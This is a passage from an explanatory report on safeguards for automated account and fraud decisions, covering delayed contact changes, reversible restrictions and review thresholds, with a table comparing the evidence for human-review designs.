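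The rule should check a fact, not replace a judgement. Bank of America's fraud filter was also a fixed rule, but a customer could meet one of its indicators without lying.

A company can also delay a change of contact details and notify the owner at the old address. In the earlier example with 1,000 mismatched addresses, reviewers approved requests from 60 thieves and 560 real owners. Suppose the company waits three days before making the approved changes, and half of the 60 targeted owners object in time. Thieves would take over 30 accounts instead of 60, but the 560 real owners would have to wait three days for their changes.

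The notice doesn't help if the thief also controls the old mailbox or the owner no longer checks it. The delay can help a thief who is already in the account, because the real owner must wait to regain control. The company could reduce this danger by blocking payments and outgoing messages until the dispute is over.

For suspected scams, a company can start with a restriction that is easy to reverse. It might stop the phone seller from taking new payments but leave her listings, messages and access to appeals in place. This reduces *W*, the harm of a wrongful action. If *W* falls from 100 times the cost of a review to 20 times, the score above which the model should act alone falls from 0.99 to 0.95, according to the earlier formula, which assumes a perfect reviewer. Reviewers would then have fewer restrictions to check and more time for permanent bans.

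A reversible restriction still does lasting damage if nobody lifts it, as with the bans that Discord's bug kept in place. A restriction that expires unless a reviewer extends it would be safer for honest users, but if the review queue is long, some scammers' restrictions would expire before review and they could resume scamming.

Support for these safeguards comes from incidents and reasoning about how the safeguards work. Neither can show how many errors each safeguard would prevent compared with a well-run review step.

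| Design | Evidence | Setting tested | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional delegation | More precise than the model alone; better than keyword rules only where the model was strong | Crowdworkers writing rules for abusive comments | Time to write and update rules; no person sees the delegated cases |
| Panels for disputed cases (Venire) | Nearly as consistent as panels for every case | Simulations with ratings of online comments | Panels for about 30% to 60% of cases |
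| Passing chats to staff | Share of chats passed on, but no measure of accuracy | WordPress.com customer support | Staff time |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Less influence from wrong advice; little or no gain in overall accuracy | Mock trials, veterinary X-rays and medical diagnosis | Less benefit from correct advice; lower satisfaction |
| Seeded cases with feedback | More rare targets found, if they resemble the seeded ones | Students searching for letters | Extra cases and slower decisions; lasting benefit unknown |
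| Independent second reviewer | More targets found | Letter searches and breast cancer screening | Roughly double the work; more false alarms if either person can raise one |
| Fixed rule for a checkable fact | Would have blocked the wrongful Instagram resets | Meta introduced it after the attack | Refuses some real owners; a bug can affect many accounts |
| Delay and notice to the old address | Reasoning only | – | Real owners wait; fails if a thief controls the old mailbox |
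| Reversible restriction | Reasoning, with Discord's bug as a warning | – | Some scammers keep partial access; honest users still lose some use of their accounts |
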